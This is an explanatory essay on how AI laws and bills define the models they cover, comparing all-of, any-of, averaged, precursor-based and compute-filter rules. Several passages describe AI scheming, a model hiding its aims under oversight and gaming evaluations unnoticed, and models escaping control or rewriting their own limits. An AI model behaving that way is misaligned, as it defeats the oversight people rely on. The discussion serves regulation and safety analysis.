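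California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, used sets of technical conditions. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* (2024), from the Institute for Law & AI, reproduces the final text, which comes to this:

covered model = (more than 10²⁶ operations AND training cost above $100 million) OR (fine-tuned from a covered model AND at least 3 × 10²⁵ further operations AND fine-tuning cost above $10 million)

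Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model. Each set described a way to make a powerful model, either from scratch or by building on someone else's.

The danger is that the drafter leaves out a route. A company can also *distil* a large model by training a small one on its outputs, and a small enough distilled model would have fallen outside both sets. New York's RAISE Act originally covered distilled models, but amendments in March 2026 removed them, according to *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026), an article by the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that favours lighter regulation.

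Each set is itself an all-of rule, so one missing ability can still keep a model from meeting it. Listing several routes reduces this problem because a model that lacks an ability needed for one route may still qualify through another. Drafting these lists takes more expertise than drafting a rule that counts abilities, though, because someone has to work out how the harm would happen. A draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asked developers to do this themselves by identifying the pathways from their models to each systemic risk.

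### Scores and averages

A rule can also combine all the abilities into one score and apply above a pass mark. The *generalised mean* covers a whole family of scores:

M = [(s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n]^(1/p)

Here s₁ to sₙ are the scores for the n abilities, and the exponent p determines how much a high score can make up for a low one. The table gives the result for a model that scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1.

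| Exponent p | Type of average | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Towards −∞ | Minimum | 0.10 |
| −1 | Harmonic mean | 0.25 |
| Towards 0 | Geometric mean | 0.43 |
| 1 | Arithmetic mean | 0.63 |
| 2 | Quadratic mean | 0.74 |
| Towards +∞ | Maximum | 0.90 |

The harmonic mean of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, for example, is 3 ÷ (1/0.9 + 1/0.9 + 1/0.1) = 3 ÷ 12.2, or about 0.25. The weak score pulls the result down so far because it contributes 10 of the 12.2.

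If every ability has the same pass mark, the minimum reaches it exactly when an all-of rule is met, and the maximum reaches it exactly when an any-of rule is met. The exponents in between are compromises that remove the sudden jump when a single ability crosses its threshold. Someone still has to choose p, and nothing about the model determines which value is right. With a pass mark of 0.5, this model passes if p is above about 0.3 and fails if it is lower.

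Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, avoids choosing one exponent by averaging the results for all exponents from −1 to 1. The measure is the area under the curve of M against p, divided by the width of that range:

coherence score = ½ ∫ M(p) dp, from p = −1 to p = 1

Fourati applied it to the ten-domain profiles that Hendrycks and colleagues published.

| Model | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean | Coherence score |
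|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| GPT-5 | 58% | 16% | 0% | 24% |

GPT-5's score falls from 58% to 24% because of its weak domains, especially its zero for storing long-term memories. Fourati points out that the lower figure is closer to the roughly 10% and 18% that two versions of GPT-5 scored on ARC-AGI-2, a set of reasoning puzzles. This is weak support, since there is no particular reason for percentages on different scales to match.

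The zero also makes the result depend on a technical choice. A single zero should make the geometric mean zero, but Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number to prevent this. Without that substitution, GPT-5's geometric mean would be 0% instead of 16%. Making the number a thousand times larger, though still tiny, would roughly double the result, because one of the ten domains is at zero and the tenth root of 1,000 is about 2. A regulator wouldn't want a legal duty to depend on such a choice.

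The coherence score rewards balance, which makes sense for measuring how general a model is but creates a larger problem for a safety rule, because a dangerous specialist gets a low score. Against a required level of 100, Model B passes on the arithmetic mean, at 106, and fails on the geometric mean, at 91. Model A's arithmetic mean over its four abilities is only 61, and its score reaches 100 only if the exponent p is at least about 3.4. A drafter who wants a score that detects dangerous specialists therefore needs exponents well above the range Fourati uses.

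Any average with a finite exponent also lets progress in a harmless area trigger a duty. For example, if Model B fell just short of the pass mark, gains in general knowledge could push it over even if it got no better at hacking or escaping control. Publishing the separate scores would at least show what had changed.

### Warnings on component abilities

Pistillo and Stix (2024), in *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing*, propose starting to share information before a dangerous ability is complete. They call its components *precursory capabilities*, the simpler skills that the dangerous action requires. In their example, a thief who wants to rob a vault must be able to pick locks, which requires skill with tools, which requires being able to hold them.

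Pistillo and Stix, of Apollo Research, arrange these skills in zones that lead to a "red line". Their main example is scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers didn't intend. In the outermost zone, the model can reason about itself and achieve goals. Closer to the red line, it can reason about people's oversight of it and see that being discovered would interfere with its goals. Closer still, it can hide its aims, first under ordinary oversight and then under strong oversight. At the red line, it can game evaluations without anyone noticing.

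Under the proposal, developers would tell a government AI safety institute about each precursor when they first found it, before releasing the model. The institute would protect the information more strictly as models approached the red line. Each step requires developers only to share information, so acting early places little burden on them.

Pistillo (2025), in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'*, goes further and proposes that companies use standardised precursors as triggers for safeguards. Pistillo acknowledges serious objections: experts may not agree on which skills lead to catastrophe, any list may be incomplete, and an international standard usually takes about three years to develop. Pistillo replies that companies could begin with the skills they agree on and let standards bodies refine the list later.

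The three-year figure is a bigger problem than that reply suggests. In the earlier example of three abilities with the same expected date, the first arrives only 1.7 years before the last, so the warning period could end before the standard was finished. An informal industry list looks like the only version that could be ready in time.

Nearly every AI agent has the outermost precursors, such as the ability to "achieve goals", so a rule that required safeguards at that point would cover almost all agents. Stronger duties should apply only once a model has skills close to the red line, such as hiding its aims under strong oversight. A precursor gives reliable warning only if the harm requires it. If a model could cause the same harm in a different way, the developer might find none of the listed precursors and wrongly conclude that the danger was far off.

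### A cheap filter first

Testing every new AI model for every dangerous ability would be very expensive, so a rule can begin with a cheap filter and test only the models that meet its criteria. S. 2938, Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, uses a compute threshold as the filter for federal testing.

Suppose developers release 1,000 models in a year, of which ten are dangerous. A filter selects 30 models, including nine of the dangerous ones, and tests detect 90% of those nine. The regulator finds about eight of the ten dangerous models with 30 evaluations instead of 1,000. But more careful testing cannot find the dangerous model that the filter removed. A filter followed by a test is an all-of rule with two elements. Model A from the earlier comparison, with only 10²⁴ training operations, would never reach the test.

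Compute has a practical advantage over abilities as a filter, because a developer can estimate it before training begins. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* says compute is also hard to manipulate, but warns that a rule built on proxies for risk can easily stop serving its purpose.

A training-compute threshold can miss dangerous models or cover harmless ones. The Center for Data Innovation notes that developers can get more ability from less training, and that some newer models do much of their computing when they answer a question, which the threshold doesn't count. Meanwhile, more companies can afford large training runs. No model on the market had used 10²⁶ operations when the Biden administration chose that figure in 2023. The research group Epoch AI projects about 30 notable models above it by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

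That growth matters less for a filter than for a complete definition. An extra model that passes a filter requires one round of tests by the regulator and developer. Under a law like California's SB 53, which assigns duties based on compute with no capability test afterward, an extra model brings continuing obligations.

SB 1047's drafters tried to correct for both kinds of error, at different times. In May 2024, the bill also covered models that developers could reasonably expect to perform as well as a 2024 model trained with 10²⁶ operations. This alternative test would have covered efficient models below the compute threshold. The final version dropped the test and required models to meet the $100 million cost condition as well as the compute threshold. At first the cost condition would have changed nothing, because 10²⁶ operations already cost more than that, but it would have excluded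 large models once computing became cheaper. The May version was better for safety, since powerful models don't become less dangerous when they become cheaper to make.

### Definitions that move

A law can also measure models against the best ones available, as the EU does with high-impact capabilities. Similarly, the Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation develop and regularly update a definition based on dangerous abilities. This would keep the regulated group small even as AI improved.

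However, a model's danger doesn't depend on its rank. If ten companies have models that could help build a biological weapon, a rule that covers only the three most advanced leaves out seven dangerous models. SB 1047's May 2024 clause was safer because it compared later models with a fixed level of performance from 2024, so a model could not fall outside it just because a rival improved. A relative definition is better suited to deciding which models to test first, since new dangers are likely to appear in the leading models, but a fixed level of ability makes more sense for safeguards.

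Someone also needs the power to change the definition. Agencies can usually act faster than legislatures and know the subject better, but companies have more ways to challenge an agency's rule in court than to challenge a statute. Lawmakers have divided this power in very different ways.

| Law or bill | Who can change the threshold |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The European Commission can amend the compute threshold |
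| SB 1047 (vetoed) | A state agency would have set the compute figures from 2027, but not the cost figures |
| S. 2938 (proposed) | The Secretary of Energy proposes a new definition, and Congress must approve it |
| SB 53 (California) | A state department makes recommendations, and the legislature decides |

Under S. 2938, Congress must approve the Secretary's proposed change through a joint resolution "enacted into law", which goes through the same steps as an ordinary bill. The proposal might put the subject on Congress's agenda, but it wouldn't make the change much faster. The Secretary's power also applies only to the bill's 10²⁶ definition. The bill has no special procedure for updating its three-part definition of superintelligence.

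California rejected a faster method. Amendments to SB 53 removed the Attorney General's power to adjust who the law covers and replaced it with yearly recommendations from the Department of Technology, according to a California Assembly analysis. The department must review the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", according to its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page. It must favour simple definitions that outsiders can verify and that let a developer know before training whether the law will apply. It must also follow any federal definition that fits the law's purposes.

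Those criteria strongly favour compute and revenue. Nobody can test a model's abilities before training it, and outsiders often lack the access to test them afterwards. The review is therefore unlikely to lead to a list of dangerous abilities. It also doesn't cover the definition of "catastrophic risk", which contains most of SB 53's "and"s and "or"s about abilities, so the arguable gap for human-guided cyberattacks would remain even if the legislature adopted every recommendation.

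The department stopped taking public comments on 1 June 2026, and its first report is due by 1 January 2027. The State of California's register of agency reports showed nothing filed as of August (*Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*), and no recommendation appears to have been published since. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight on 18 November. The outcome may soon matter more, because if those standards use SB 53's definitions, the definitions will decide more than who has to publish a framework and report incidents.

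### Redrafting S. 2938

S. 2938's definition of superintelligence shows what two of these designs would change. The original, in short form, is:

original = long autonomous work AND breadth AND self-modification

The simplest redraft replaces "all of the characteristics" with "at least two of the characteristics":

2-of-3 = (autonomous work AND breadth) OR (autonomous work AND self-modification) OR (breadth AND self-modification)

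A redraft based on routes has to start from the harms. The bill's own list of AI incidents includes loss of control and threats to critical infrastructure such as power grids. One possible version is:

routes = (autonomous work AND breadth) OR (autonomous work AND self-modification) OR (hacking good enough for a person to use it to disable critical infrastructure)

On the first two routes, the model might escape control by itself, because it can either do most of what people can or rewrite its own limits. On the third, a person supplies the planning and persistence, so the model needs only one ability.

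The table uses the strict reading of each characteristic and assumes that a cyber score of 100 is enough for the third route.

| | Original | 2-of-3 | Routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A (specialist) | No, has none of three | No, has none of three | Yes, through hacking |
| Model B (one gap) | No, has two of three | Yes, through autonomous work and breadth | Yes, through the same pair and through hacking |
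| Model C (even, middling) | No, has none of three | No, has none of three | No, completes no route |

Model C falls short on every ability, so no rearrangement of "and" and "or" would cover it. Of the 16 possible combinations of the four abilities, the original definition covers two, the 2-of-3 rule covers eight, and the routes cover eleven.

The 2-of-3 redraft is almost as clear as the original, since it changes only a few words. It covers too much because the self-modification item includes the word "potentially", so many models that write code might meet it. Such a model would then need only one more characteristic, so a coding agent that worked for a week but knew little outside software would count as a superintelligence. Deleting "potentially" would fix much of this. The loose wording does less damage in the original, which still requires the other two characteristics.

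The routes make the definition less clear. Evaluators would need to agree on how much hacking ability is enough to disable critical infrastructure, which is at least as hard as deciding which targets are "reasonably hardened" under OpenAI's definition. The label would also have to change, because few people would call Model A a superintelligence. "High-risk AI system" would be more accurate. The hacking route would also cover some tools that defenders use to find flaws in their own networks, so any duty attached to it would need an exception or a separate form of access for defenders.

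A developer that has to show the definition isn't met would also have more to prove. Under the original, it only has to show that one characteristic is missing, while under the 2-of-3 rule it has to rule out two. Under the routes, it also has to rule out at least two, hacking and long autonomous work, because the other two routes both require long autonomous work.

The routes version leaves out one pair that the 2-of-3 rule includes, breadth with self-modification, on the theory that a model that loses track of its work after an hour can't escape by itself. That might be a mistake, because a model that can modify itself could give itself the persistence it lacks. The bill's phrase "can easily be modified" might cover such a model, but a careful drafter would probably add the pair as a fourth route and accept slightly wider coverage.

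Over-coverage would do little harm under S. 2938 as it stands, because no developer's duty depends on the definition. The 2-of-3 version would be an easy improvement to the bill. If Congress later attached a ban or criminal penalties to the definition, the routes would be worth the extra drafting, because a developer could at least see which combination of abilities brought its model under the law.
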